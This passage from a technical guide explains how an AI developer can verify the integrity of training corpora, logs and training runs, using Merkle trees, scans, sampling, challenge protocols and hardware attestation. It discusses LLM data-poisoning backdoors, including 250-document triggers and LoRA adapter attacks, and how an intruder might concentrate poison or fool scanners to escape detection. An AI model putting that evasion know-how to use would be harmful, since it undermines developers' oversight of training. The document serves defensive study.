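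CloudTrail covers only AWS, so the developer needs its own log for Lustre, the local disks and the job scheduler. A private transparency log would be the best fit. The witnesses receive only the log's size, its root hash and a consistency proof, not the entries. However, a proof can contain the hash of a single entry. If the entry is short, such as a change of learning rate, an outsider could identify it by hashing likely values until one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this.

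A public log lets outsiders check the most, but it reveals the developer's release schedule, and the developer cannot remove an entry it regrets publishing. A public log makes sense for models that the developer publishes anyway. For the internal log, the developer could run its own Merkle tree, save the entries to locked storage in a separate account and have outside witnesses sign the checkpoints.

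### What each entry costs

The cryptography adds little delay. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) describes records that are all the same size, however large the event. A program turns each event into a fixed number of hashes, for example of the inputs, the outputs, the model version and the environment, then signs them together. It can link the signed records in a hash chain or a Merkle tree. Kao suggests eight to twelve hashes per record. With twelve 32-byte hashes and a 64-byte signature, a record takes up 448 bytes. A reader cannot tell from a record how large the event was, but verifying the record also requires the original event, so the developer has to keep both.

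The last column below applies each measured rate to 200,000 entries, one for every shard in the corpus:

| System | Work per entry | Measured time per entry | 200,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakrani | Hash chain, no signature | 22.4 microseconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Kao | Several hashes and a signature, one processor thread | 28.4 microseconds | 5.7 seconds |
| Crosby and Wallach | Merkle tree and a signature, one processor core in 2009 | about 570 microseconds | just under 2 minutes |

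These figures come from different machines and programming languages, so they can't be used to rank the designs. All three are small next to the time it takes to copy 200 TB. Nakrani's test program took 0.24 microseconds to add an event to a plain list, so the chain was 93 times slower. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. Crosby and Wallach's log was six times faster when other hardware computed the signatures.

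Kao's measurements call for some caution because they use synthetic events and Kao works for a company that has applied for patents on parts of the implementation. Kao describes the scaling across processor cores as nearly linear, but 16 cores handled only about eight times as many events as one thread. Kao also claims "non-equivocation", defined as the difficulty of finding two different sequences that produce the same chain value. An operator could show two readers two chains with different heads without violating that definition, so the developer would still need witnesses.

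### Events that never reached the log

Chains, trees and witnesses protect the entries that a program wrote, but they provide no evidence about events that no program recorded. If an engineer replaces shard 41,207 in a staging directory that the training machine's audit rules don't cover, the log will still pass every test in this section. Nakrani assumes that programs record events accurately, and Schneier and Kelsey note that after a break-in a machine will log whatever the intruder wants.

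Entries can also go missing without an intruder. When Zhao and colleagues tested several Linux loggers under heavy load, the existing ones lost between 31% and 98% of entries, while Nitro lost almost none. Nitro was 10 to 25 times faster than the existing loggers in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times faster on more realistic workloads. The stress tests probably overstate the losses on an ordinary day, but a training machine is busy when it is staging thousands of shards, which is when the developer most wants a complete record.

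Sequence numbers reveal some of these losses. The transfer job on cluster A numbers each event before sending it to the log. If the log receives events 5,031 and 5,033, the developer knows that 5,032 is missing. The job has to assign the numbers, because a log that numbers events on arrival will leave no gap for one that never arrived. The job also has to keep its counter across restarts. An intruder who controls the job can still write a shard without using a number, which leaves no gap in the sequence.

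Sequence numbers don't help if a source stops sending events, since no later event arrives to expose the gap. Each source should also send a heartbeat, a short entry at regular intervals with the number of its latest event. With one heartbeat a minute, an intruder who stops the logger for ten minutes, or deletes the last ten minutes of the log, leaves about ten heartbeats missing. CloudTrail's empty hourly digests serve the same purpose. A logger can send heartbeats while failing to record some events, so the developer should still repeat the marked-file test on each path.

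The strongest of these measures is to refuse a write until the log has its record. The developer takes away direct write access to the corpus and sends every change through a gateway program:

1. The transfer job tells the gateway which shards it wants to write, with their new hashes and the approval.
2. The gateway sends this record to the log.
3. The log returns an inclusion proof and a checkpoint signed by enough witnesses.
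4. The gateway checks the proof and the signatures, writes the shards and logs that it has finished.

If the gateway crashes between steps 3 and 4, the log will contain a planned change with no completion entry, which an engineer can find and resolve. The gateway cannot produce a finished write with no record. However, no one can update the corpus while the log or too many of its witnesses are offline. Waiting for a record before every small operation would also be slow. Zhao and colleagues say that loggers which save each event to protected storage before letting the machine continue have a substantial overhead. A delay of a few seconds would hardly matter for the corpus, because one record can cover all 312 filtered shards, but it might matter for the many small writes on local disks.

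When reading, the clusters can similarly refuse any manifest that comes without an inclusion proof. This resembles the plan for Certificate Transparency, in which browsers would eventually reject certificates that aren't in a log, forcing issuers to log them all. If an intruder gets the release service to sign an altered manifest, every cluster will then reject it unless the intruder logs it, where the monitor can see it.

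Neither rule stops an administrator with root access to cluster A's storage servers from writing to the disks without going through the gateway. The log won't record that write, so the developer can find it only by reading the shard and comparing its hash with the one in the manifest.

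## Comparing each copy with the manifest and the log

A scanner looks for altered shards on cluster A by comparing three hashes for each file: the one recorded in the signed manifest, the one derived from the change log, and one it computes from the bytes on disk.

Checking the disk against the manifest alone would miss an altered shard that a compromised release service had signed. Checking it against the log as well would catch the alteration, because the log contains no change to that shard and the hash expected from the log is still the old one.

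For each replica, the scanner works through six steps:

1. Fetch the current manifest and the log. Check the manifest's signature and release number, and check that the log extends the last version the witnesses signed.
2. Work out from the log which hash each file should have. Start from the last release that passed this comparison and apply the recorded changes in order. Use the copy records only to see which release this replica should hold by now.
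3. List every file in the replica, including any that the manifest omits, and hash each one.
4. Compare the three hashes for each path.
5. For each mismatch, look for log entries added since step 1 and hash the file again. A scan takes hours, and someone may have had good reason to replace the shard in the meantime.
6. Add the result to the log, with the release, the start and end times, the number of files and any mismatches.

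### The five possible results

Three hashes can agree or differ in only five ways. In the table, X, Y and Z stand for different hashes.

| Manifest | Log | Disk | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | X | The file is approved, recorded and intact | None |
| X | X | Y | Unlogged change: someone or something replaced, damaged or rolled back the file | Stop runs from reading it, save the altered copy for the investigation, then restore the file from the origin |
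| X | Y | Y | Someone recorded a change that the current release doesn't include, or a new release hasn't arrived yet | Look for an approval, then finish the copy or undo the change |
| X | Y | X | Unlogged change: someone undid a recorded change without a record, or approved a file that no change record explains | Stop new runs and find out how the hash entered the manifest |
| X | Y | Z | Unlogged change on top of a recorded but unapproved one | Isolate the file as above, and trace the recorded change too |

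A compromised release service would produce a file that matches its signed manifest but not the log. This result is easy to dismiss because the manifest matches.

The same table covers missing and extra files if the scanner treats "no file" as another possible value. A shard that is on disk but in neither the manifest nor the log counts as X, X, Y. So does a shard that the developer removed for legal reasons but that cluster C still holds.

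The scanner should also look up every unexpected hash in the old manifests. If it finds the hash there, the next step is to check the copy job. A hash that appears in no manifest is more worrying.

### What a full scan costs and how soon it finds a change

If cluster A's file system has 5 GB/s of read bandwidth available, reading the 200 TB corpus takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. Cluster B can scan its own copy at the same time. A single processor core can't hash data that fast, so several cores or machines must split the work. At the same rate, the 1.4 TB checkpoint takes less than five minutes, and the configuration takes no noticeable time.

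The interval between scans determines how long a change goes unnoticed. If the scanner reads each shard once every T hours and reports mismatches immediately, a change made at a random moment waits T/2 hours on average and T hours at most. If the scanner reports only at the end of a scan that lasts D hours, the average rises to (T + D)/2 and the maximum to T + D. With immediate reports and a fixed reading order, the options are:

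| Pattern | Read bandwidth | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous scans at full speed | 5 GB/s all the time | 5.6 hours | 11 hours |
| One scan a day | 5 GB/s for 11 hours a day | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| One scan a week, at full speed | 5 GB/s for 11 hours a week | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| One scan a week, spread evenly | 0.33 GB/s all the time | 3.5 days | 7 days |

Scans can miss a change that someone reverses before the next scan. If an intruder swaps a shard for six hours at a random time, a weekly scan has a 6/168, or 3.6%, chance of reading it during those hours. An intruder who knows the reading order can avoid that risk by swapping the shard just after the scanner reads it.

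Reading the shards in a new random order each time prevents this, but it makes the delays less even. In a scan spread over the week, a shard may be read early one week and late the next, which raises the average delay from 3.5 days to about 4.1 and the longest to almost 14.

### Checking a random sample

A developer that can't spare the bandwidth for frequent full scans can check randomly chosen shards. If someone has altered a fraction f of the shards, one random check misses the change with probability 1 − f, and k independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^k. Therefore:

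```
P(finding at least one altered shard) = 1 - (1 - f)^k
checks needed for 99%:  k = ln(0.01) / ln(1 - f)
```

For f = 1%, k is 458.2, so the developer needs 459 checks. The size of the corpus doesn't appear in the formula, so 459 checks would be enough for a corpus ten times as large. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues give nearly the same figure in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*. If 1% of 10,000 blocks are damaged, checking 460 blocks at random detects the damage with a probability above 99%.

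The formula allows the checker to pick the same shard twice. If the checker never repeats a shard, the chance of detection is slightly higher, and the difference matters when few shards have changed. With one altered shard in 200,000, checking k different shards finds it with probability k/200,000, so the developer needs 198,000 checks for a 99% chance of detection.

| Altered shards | Different shards to check for 99% | Reading time at 5 GB/s |
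|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 458 | 1.5 minutes |
| 200 | about 4,550 | 15 minutes |
| 20 | about 41,100 | 2.3 hours |
| 2 | 180,000 | 10 hours |
| 1 | 198,000 | 11 hours |

Sampling is a quick way to discover that a cluster holds the wrong corpus or missed a large update, but using it to find one or two altered shards takes almost as much work as a full scan.

### Small edits in a large corpus

An intruder who wants to poison a model can choose how many shards to alter. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents, about 1.7 MB in total, were enough. If the intruder hides one document in each of 250 shards, a check of about 3,650 random shards takes 12 minutes of reading and has a 99% chance of finding at least one altered shard. If the intruder puts all 250 documents in one shard, the developer again has to check 198,000 shards for the same chance of finding it.

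Poisoned examples may be less effective when they are concentrated in fewer batches (a batch is the set of examples a model learns from in one step). In a side experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch. When the share was higher, it took more poisoned examples to make the backdoor work. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of learning steps on poisoned data, but they didn't test this.

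This gives the developer little protection, because a training program that shuffles documents across shards would spread the poison out again.

More demanding backdoors need more poisoned documents, but not necessarily more poisoned shards. The 500,000 documents that Hu and colleagues used would fit into one shard. With only 50,000, the model produced the malicious command on at most 1.1% of prompts with the rare-string trigger.

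The developer could sample documents instead of shards. Checking a random 1.8% of the 50 billion documents would find at least one of the 250 poisoned ones with 99% probability, even if they were all in the same shard. This would mean reading about 3.7 TB instead of 200 TB, but in some 910 million small, scattered reads. According to Ateniese and colleagues, disk drives read sequential data more than ten times faster than scattered data, so the check would be at most about five times faster than reading all 200 TB. The checker would also need the 1.6 TB list of document hashes or a proof for every document. An intruder who needed to change only one document would still have a 98.2% chance of escaping detection.

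The developer has no reason to sample fine-tuning data, because these datasets are often small enough to hash in full within seconds. Sampling could also miss an attack, since some attacks need far fewer poisoned examples than the one in *SilentCall*. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested poison in the training data for an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an existing model. In a single run per setting, the attack succeeded every time with 25 poisoned examples and 1.7% of the time with 10.

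### Checking a replica without trusting its own report

A scan is only as reliable as the program that reports the hashes. If cluster B's administrators run the scanner, an intruder with their permissions can replace it with one that copies the expected hashes from the manifest without reading the shards.

The security team can avoid this by running the scanner on its own machine, with read-only access to cluster B's file system. For cluster C, the easiest full scan is S3's own checksum job. AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces a new way to verify the content of stored datasets* (2025) describes the job's automatic reports as proof that datasets remain intact over time. *Checksum Verification*, from the digital-preservation service DuraCloud, cautions that such reports rely on one provider's claims and that the strictest compliance standards require an independent audit. It recommends computing checksums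 before upload, keeping a separate list and recomputing them after download.

The security team can also send each cluster a challenge that it can't answer from the manifest:

1. The team picks shards at random and generates a new random number r.
2. The cluster computes H(r ‖ shard) for each of them and returns the results within a time limit.
3. A machine next to the origin checks its copies of the same shards against the manifest, then computes the same values from them.
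4. The team compares the two sets of values.

The random number r has to come before the shard when the two are hashed. SHA-256 processes data from start to finish, so if r came last, the cluster could save the state of the calculation at the end of the original shard, alter the shard and still answer every challenge. Both r and the choice of shards must also be new for each challenge. *AEC-DS* (2026), which describes a decentralised storage system, uses a fresh random value in every audit so that a server can't reuse an old proof.

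With 460 shards per challenge, each side reads 460 GB, which takes about a minute and a half at 5 GB/s. If cluster B still held the 312 unfiltered shards from corpus-13, one challenge would have a 51% chance of revealing this, and five daily challenges would have a 97% chance.

A correct answer shows that the cluster can produce the approved bytes, but not that its training jobs read them. An intruder who alters shard 41,207 can keep the original in a hidden directory and use it to answer. The time limit makes it harder to fetch the original from elsewhere, but it doesn't help if the hidden copy is on the same disks.

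### Provable data possession

An auditor without a copy of the corpus can ask for random documents with their Merkle proofs and check them against the signed root. A document and its proof take up about 5 KB together, so a sample of 460 comes to about 2.4 MB. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) combines Merkle trees with random sampling in this way.

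Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, introduced a method in which the server doesn't send back any of the data. The owner first computes a tag for each block with a secret key and stores the tags beside the file. To answer a challenge, the server combines the requested blocks and their tags into two short values. In simplified notation, for blocks 1, 2 and so on:

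```
tag for block i:   T_i = ( h(W_i) · g^(b_i) )^d  mod N
challenge:         random positions, random multipliers a_i, and g^s
answer, part 1:    T = T_1^(a_1) · T_2^(a_2) · ...  mod N
answer, part 2:    p = H( (g^s)^(a_1·b_1 + a_2·b_2 + ...)  mod N )
```

Here b_i is the block read as a large number, and W_i is a secret value tied to the block's position. N is the product of two secret primes, g is a public number, and s is a new secret for each challenge. Only the owner knows the exponent d and the exponent e that reverses it. The owner raises T to the power e and divides out the h(W_i) terms, which leaves g raised to the weighted sum of the blocks. The owner then raises this to the power s and hashes it. The result must equal p.

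A server that has altered a block can't compute a valid tag for the new version because it doesn't know d. The multipliers change with every challenge, so the server can't keep precomputed sums of blocks in place of the blocks. Ateniese and colleagues offer a faster version of the scheme without multipliers, but it shows only that the server has the sum of the requested blocks.

In Ateniese and colleagues' example, a 4 GB file has a million blocks of 4 KB. The tags take up 128 MB, the challenge 168 bytes and the answer 148 bytes. For the invented corpus, the developer would have to compute about 50 billion tags, which would take up about 6.4 TB per replica. That effort makes sense for an owner who has deleted the original or an auditor who isn't allowed to see the data. The developer here still has the origin, and Juels and Kaliski (2007) note in *PORs* that an owner with a copy can compare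 random blocks instead.

Provable data possession also relies on sampling, so it too can miss small edits. Ateniese and colleagues say that spot checks cannot detect damage to a small part of the data, such as one byte.

### Proofs of retrievability

Juels and Kaliski dealt with small amounts of damage by making them repairable. A proof of retrievability is meant to show that the owner can get the whole file back. Before storing the file, the owner prepares it in four steps:

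1. Add error-correcting data, which turns each group of 223 blocks into 255. The owner can then repair up to 16 damaged blocks in a group.
2. Encrypt all the blocks.
3. Add sentinels, which are random check blocks that look just like the encrypted data.
4. Shuffle everything into a secret order.

To check the file, the owner requests some of the sentinels, blocks whose positions only the owner knows, and compares them with their expected values. If the server flips three random bits, the check will probably miss the change, but the owner can still recover the whole file. To make any group of blocks unrecoverable, the server has to damage at least 17 blocks in that group. Since it can't tell which blocks are in the same group, it would have to damage blocks all over the file, and would then probably damage some sentinels.

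Juels and Kaliski work this out for a 2 GB file, which grows by about 15%. The owner adds a million sentinels and checks 1,000 a day. Each sentinel works only once, so the supply lasts almost three years. If the server has damaged 0.5% of the blocks, each daily check has at least a 71.3% chance of detecting the damage, so the chance that 12 checks all miss it is less than 1 in a million. The chance that this much damage makes the file unrecoverable is less than 1 in 200,000.

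With error correction, any loss is either small enough to repair or large enough for sampling to detect. Ateniese and colleagues estimate that adding error correction to their method can reduce the chance of undetected, irreparable damage from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion.

But this doesn't help the developer find 250 poisoned documents. The training program reads plain shards, so the model learns from the poisoned text even if the error-correcting data could restore the original. To benefit from the repair, the program would have to decode every shard before using it. With Juels and Kaliski's design, that means decrypting 200 TB and putting its blocks back in order. Ateniese and colleagues leave the original data in place and hide only the added blocks, so reading stays fast, but the program reads altered blocks without detecting the change. The program could verify every block as it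 loads, but an ordinary hash would also reveal the edit at that point.

Juels and Kaliski also designed their method for files that don't change. If the owner updates a few blocks, whoever runs the server can tell that these aren't sentinels and can later damage them with little risk of detection. For a corpus in which one filter rewrites 312 shards, the developer would have to re-encode the affected data after each release.

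### Why agreement between copies proves little

The clusters can compare their copies by exchanging only 32-byte Merkle roots. If the roots differ, at least one copy is wrong or out of date. Matching roots show only that the copies are the same. If an engineer altered shard 41,207 at the origin before the transfer, all three clusters would hold the altered version, and a majority vote among them would confirm it. A bug in the shared transfer job could have the same effect.

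The roots also have to be computed from fresh reads of each copy. AWS notes that S3 can preserve an object's stored checksum when it replicates the object, and can list stored checksums in an inventory report. Such a list can quickly reveal overwritten shards, but matching entries don't verify the bytes currently on each disk.

Distributed databases routinely use Merkle trees to find where copies differ. *Amazon's Dynamo* (2007) describes a data store whose servers keep a separate tree for each range of records they share. To find one altered shard in the invented corpus, two clusters would exchange roots and then send each other at most 36 hashes, or 1,152 bytes, apiece.

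Some databases use smaller trees to save memory. DataStax's *Manual repair* explains that Cassandra, an open-source database, limits its trees to about 32,000 leaves. If a server holds a million partitions (groups of records) and one is damaged, the tree narrows the search to about 30 partitions, and Cassandra resends them all. The manifest's tree has a leaf for every shard, so it identifies the exact shard that changed.

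These databases synchronise copies after failures, but their trees can't show which version someone approved. According to DataStax's *Anti-entropy repair*, Cassandra updates every replica to the newest version. If the developer's clusters worked this way and an intruder altered a shard on cluster B, the altered shard would be the newest version, and the repair would overwrite the good copies on clusters A and C. Deleted data can also return, as when Dynamo merges conflicting versions of a shopping cart and removed items reappear. The developer can use the tree comparison to locate differences, but it should restore a shard only from a copy that matches the signed manifest.

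### A schedule for the three clusters

No single check is both quick and thorough, so the developer combines several. *Dynamic Audit Services for Integrity Verification* similarly pairs random queries with periodic verification. For the running example, a reasonable schedule is:

| When | Check | Where |
|---|---|---|
| During every copy | Hash each shard and compare it with the manifest before marking the copy complete | All clusters |
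| Throughout the week | Full scan in random order at 0.33 GB/s | Clusters A and B |
| Once a week | S3 checksum job on the exact versions in the manifest | Origin and cluster C's bucket |
| Before a major run | Full scan, at 5 GB/s on clusters A and B or by checksum job on cluster C | The cluster that will train |
| Once a day, at a random time | Challenge on 460 random shards | All clusters |
| Once a day and before each use | Full hash of the approved checkpoint | Every store that holds it |
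| Every hour and at every launch | Hash of the configuration, including the resolved settings at launch | All clusters |

Hashing during a copy adds little work because the transfer job already reads the data, and it catches a truncated or wrong shard before any run can use it. For cluster C, the developer can supply a checksum when it uploads a shard to the origin. AWS says that S3 then computes its own checksum and compares the two before storing the object. The transfer job's hash covers the bytes it sent, so a disk fault during or after the write will show up only in a later scan.

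The weekly scan is meant to find a single altered shard, which sampling would almost certainly miss. Spread over the week, it uses about 7% of the spare bandwidth. The developer should include the origin in the scan because every cluster copies from it. Daily scans may be worthwhile if a run is expensive enough, since a later alarm means discarding more training. The scan before a major run matters for the same reason. It ensures that no shard has gone unchecked for more than about 11 hours when the run starts.

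The daily challenge checks the scanner. It has only a 1 in 435 chance of selecting a particular shard, but it would soon expose a cluster that has missed a large update while its scanner reports no problems. The team sends it at a random time so that nobody can prepare for it.

An intruder with root access to cluster A's storage servers could still defeat this schedule by making them send the original shard to the security team's scanner and the altered one to the training machines. Running some scans from randomly chosen training machines makes this harder, because the servers then can't identify a scan by the machine that requests the data.

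## Recording what a training run actually read

If a storage server can send an intact shard to the scanner and an altered one to a training machine, the training program has to check the bytes it receives before the model trains on them.

Even without an intruder, a run can also use unapproved data or settings when the scan is accurate. A data-loading library on cluster A may keep reading last month's shards from its own cache while the scanner checks the current ones on Lustre. A staging job may overwrite a shard an hour after the scanner hashed it. On cluster B, the configuration file may match the manifest while a leftover command-line argument doubles the learning rate.

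Security engineers call the delay between checking a file and using it a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. A few milliseconds can be enough to swap the file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a tool that verifies a model's weights when a program loads them. Its sample code checks the file at a path, then opens that path again to load the model. If someone replaced the file in between, the program would load unverified weights. A safer program reads the file once, then hashes and uses that copy in memory.

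### Verifying each shard as the run reads it

The data loader is the part of the training program that reads files and passes batches to the model. At launch, it checks the manifest's signature and keeps the list of hashes in memory. It then handles each shard in four steps:

1. Read the whole shard into memory that no other program can write to.
2. Hash those bytes and compare the result with the manifest.
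3. If the hashes match, split the shard into documents and tokens from the same memory, without reopening the file.
4. If they don't match, save the bytes for the investigation, log the mismatch and fetch the shard again from the origin.

Skipping a bad shard would be quicker than fetching it again, but an intruder could then remove data from the training by damaging it.

This check takes little compute. Hashing 200 TB takes about 170 hours on one processor core at about 0.33 GB/s, the speed of Gan and Ghodsi's slowest GPT2-XL test on an ordinary processor. Spread over 1,000 machines, the work takes one core on each machine ten minutes.

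The estimate assumes that the loader reads whole shards. If it instead picks single documents from across the corpus, it must either hash a gigabyte to verify each 4 KB document or store a separate hash or proof for every document. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run designed for auditing, in which the program shuffles the order of the shards and then the documents within each shard. A loader that uses this order avoids the problem because it can verify one shard at a time.

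Memory mapping creates another gap. Many loaders map a dataset into memory, so the operating system fetches each piece from disk only when the program needs it. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone can then alter the file after the program has measured it. As the program samples each record, their system hashes it together with its position in the dataset and multiplies the result into a running value that doesn't depend on the sampling order. Replacing a record or swapping two in the dataset changes the final value.

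In a test on one NVIDIA H100 GPU, this added 5.6% to the training time of a 124-million-parameter model. Loading the whole dataset into protected memory and hashing it once added only 0.014%. Updating the running value is slow because each record takes about 2.4 milliseconds of arithmetic on very large numbers. The 50 billion documents in the invented corpus would take about 33,000 core-hours, roughly 200 times as long as hashing whole shards.

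Gan and Ghodsi's system uses a running value that takes less computation and calculates it on the GPU. With batches of 32 items, verification took 13% of the data-loading time for an image dataset and 5% for a text dataset, compared with 41% and 76% on a CPU. The system supports only NVIDIA GPUs, and it compares the total with the signed value only after loading every batch. In a run that reads the corpus once, the developer would learn about an altered shard only after the model had trained on it, whereas the shard-by-shard check stops it beforehand.

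### Recording the batches and their order

A training run that reads only approved shards can still use some twice, leave some out or change their order. Chantasantitam and colleagues note that reordering the data may affect a model's properties, including its fairness. The developer therefore needs to record each batch as well as each shard.

Ordinary data loaders make it awkward to record what a run read, because changing the number of machines changes which documents go into each batch. *OPEN-1B* avoids this by defining one long stream of training text from the random seed and the corpus manifests. The program cuts the stream into numbered windows of equal length before dividing them among the machines, so a run restarted on fewer machines still gets the same batches.

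Suppose the invented run trains on 20 million tokens per step, in 2,500 windows of 8,000 tokens. At four bytes of text per token, the corpus contains 50 trillion tokens, so one pass takes 2.5 million steps. For each step t, the program computes:

```
window hash:   w_j = H(j ‖ tokens in window j)
batch hash:    b_t = Merkle root of the 2,500 window hashes, in order
chain value:   c_t = H(c_(t-1) ‖ t ‖ b_t)
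```

Hashing the tokens instead of the text also reveals a change to the tokeniser. This takes about as long as hashing the shards if the program stores each token in four bytes.

The manifest contains no batch hashes to compare these with, so an auditor has to rebuild some batches. For a randomly chosen step, the auditor works out the order from the seed, fetches the one or two approved shards needed, tokenises them and compares the resulting batch hash with the recorded one. As with random shards, 459 checks are enough for a 99% chance of detection if 1% of the batches are wrong.

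*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a similar chain in which each entry lists the document IDs in the batch. The list shows whether the run used a document, but an altered document may keep its old ID unless the ID is a hash of the content. The entries also include a commitment to the model's weights, either after every step or at chosen checkpoints. Checkpoints are the sensible choice for a 1.4 TB model, since *Trusting What You Cannot See* warns that hashing large tensors from start to finish would slow training significantly.

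### Recording the launch and signing the result

The launch record should contain the canonical hash of the resolved configuration, the hash of the container image, and the hash of the starting weights (or the seed, if the run initializes new weights). The launcher should supply the image hash, because a program inside an altered container can't be relied on to report its image correctly.

A long run usually has many launches, because machines fail and engineers restart the run from its latest checkpoint, sometimes with different settings. They may also lower the learning rate while the run continues. Each restart needs its own launch record, and each change during the run needs an entry recording the step at which it took effect.

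When the run ends, the program hashes the final weights and sends the complete record to the training service, which signs it with a key that the training machines can't use. Signing only at the end would give an intruder weeks to rewrite the record. The program should therefore send the latest chain value to the tamper-evident log every hour. (*Training Witnesses* (2026) similarly streams its evidence to the verifier instead of storing it on the training machines.)

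For run 512, part of the record might look like this:

```
run:       512, cluster A            output: checkpoint-14, root d7e0...
corpus:    corpus-14, root c41d...

launch 1:  steps 1 to 1310000        start: new weights, seed 7741
           config 08fa...            image b916...
launch 2:  steps 1310001 to 2500000  start: saved weights, root 2ae6...
           config 08fa...            image b916...

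shard 041206   expected 7a90...   read 7a90...   machine 0388
shard 041207   expected e2f3...   read e2f3...   machine 1142

step 1   from shard 118530, document 1       batch 6c1d...   chain 02b7...
step 2   from shard 118530, document 20013   batch f840...   chain 9d35...

signer:    training service
```

If the run had used last month's corpus, the "read" hashes of the 312 filtered shards would differ from the expected ones. If launch 2 had doubled the learning rate, its configuration hash would no longer be 08fa...

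The record is small unless the developer wants details of every document:

| Part of the record | Entries | Bytes per entry | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches | 40 | 10,000 | 0.4 MB |
| Shard reads | 200,000 | 100 | 20 MB |
| Batches | 2.5 million | 80 | 200 MB |
| Optional: every window hash | 6.25 billion | 32 | 200 GB |
| Optional: every document's ID | 50 billion | 8 | 400 GB |

The first three rows total about 220 MB, roughly a millionth of the corpus. The developer can leave out the optional rows because an auditor can recompute them from the seed and the approved shards.

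*AIBoMGen* describes a working prototype of a platform that produces signed training records. The platform downloads the dataset, model and configuration, trains the model in a container, then hashes everything and signs an in-toto record. Because the platform hashes the inputs after training, the record is reliable only if nobody could change them during the run. Users therefore cannot run their own code on the training machines, and only the platform can write to the storage. The prototype supports only a few approved TensorFlow workflows, which would be too restrictive for a developer that changes its training code every day.

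### How much detail FG-Trac records

Some developers need a history of every training example, for instance to tell a patient whether a model learned from their scan. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, built a system called FG-Trac for this purpose. It keeps five kinds of log:

- a hashed identifier for each user or subject
- each sample's role, such as training or testing
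- how much attention the model paid to each type of input, such as scans or patient details
- scores that estimate how each training sample affected particular predictions
- training events, with times, costs and model versions

FG-Trac combines the logs into a Merkle tree and periodically writes the root to a blockchain.

The researchers tested it on a small image classifier and on a model that predicts autism or ADHD from brain scans and patient details:

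| Model and dataset | Time per epoch without FG-Trac | With FG-Trac | Log size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 9.31 s | 9.47 s | 1,199 MB |
| Brain-scan model, ABIDE (871 people) | 0.53 s | 1.31 s | 1,072 MB |
| Brain-scan model, ADHD-200 (582 people) | 0.28 s | 0.83 s | 479 MB |

The image classifier slowed by under 2%, which is less than the variation between its epochs (passes through the training data). The brain-scan model took 2.5 to 2.9 times as long, which Chen and colleagues attribute to logging each batch and saving gradients for the influence scores. A developer that only wants to know what a run read can leave those scores out. Accuracy hardly changed for either model.

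The image classifier's log averages about 240 bytes for each time the model read one of the 50,000 training images. At that rate, one pass through the invented corpus would produce about 12 TB of logs. That is practical to store alongside a 200 TB corpus, but it is more than 50,000 times the size of the batch record.

Chen and colleagues recomputed the Merkle roots after training, and every one matched the blockchain. This shows that the logs were intact, but the researchers didn't report testing whether FG-Trac would detect altered logs or data. FG-Trac identifies a sample by a hash of its user's ID, so a scan altered before training would keep the same identifier. The developer would still need a hash of the scan itself to detect the change. The researchers acknowledge that FG-Trac doesn't protect against an operator who bypasses the logging.

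### Signing the stages before training

A loader compares finished shards with the manifest, so it can't detect changes made to the data before the manifest was built. *Poisoned Acoustics* proposes that each stage of data preparation sign its output before the next stage uses it. The paper lists six places where an attacker could write to its unsigned pipeline, including the recordings, the labels, the code that converts sound into spectrograms (images of sound) and the division into training and test sets.

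In the proposed pipeline, each leaf of a Merkle tree covers a recording's ID, label, sound file and spectrogram. Before loading any data, the training program recomputes the tree's root and compares it with the signed root. Changing a single label is enough to cause a mismatch. In the paper's demonstration, the program found a mismatch in a poisoned manifest and stopped.

The paper doesn't report how long the check takes. The program checks the root before loading, so data could change between the check and the load. That gap would be short for 9,600 recordings, but reading the invented corpus takes 11 hours, so someone could have hours to alter the first shards after the program checks them. The developer should sign each stage and also keep the loader check.

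### Attesting the software that wrote the record

An engineer with root access to a training machine could change the loader so that it reads an altered version of shard 41,207 and records the approved hash (e2f3...). The training service would sign this false record because it has no other information about what the loader read.

Remote attestation makes such a change to the software visible. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, including the operating system outside it. With Intel's TDX technology, this can be a whole virtual machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues combine it with an NVIDIA GPU, in roughly these steps:

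1. The requester sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
2. The processor hashes the virtual machine's software as it starts.
3. The training program hashes the data, configuration and starting model as it uses them, and the trained model at the end.
4. The GPU produces a signed report on its firmware and security settings.
5. The processor's security hardware signs a report that covers the software hash, the random number and the program's measurements, including the GPU's report.
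6. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the software hash with that of a build that the developer has reviewed.

If the engineer changed the loader before the virtual machine started, the software hash would no longer match that of the reviewed software. The developer can add the hash of the whole training record to the measurements, which ties all 2.5 million batch entries to the reviewed software. In the tests, producing the two reports took about a second.

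The GPU needs to be inside the protected environment too. According to Chantasantitam and colleagues, an earlier system called Atlas left it outside and hashed whole files, so someone could change data after it was checked but before it was used. A report from the CPU can show which batches the loader sent, but not what reached an unprotected GPU.

### What current hardware supports

NVIDIA's H100 and newer Blackwell GPUs can produce these reports. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which are processor features, can protect a whole virtual machine. A developer training on other accelerators should find out whether they can sign a report on their own firmware and encrypt their links to other chips.

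Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown from protected mode on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. Protected mode encrypts the links between the processor and the GPUs and between the GPUs themselves. Training in a 16-bit number format took 10 to 13% longer, entirely because of the encrypted traffic between GPUs. That would add six to eight days to a 60-day run. Protected mode also disables NVIDIA's GPU profiling.

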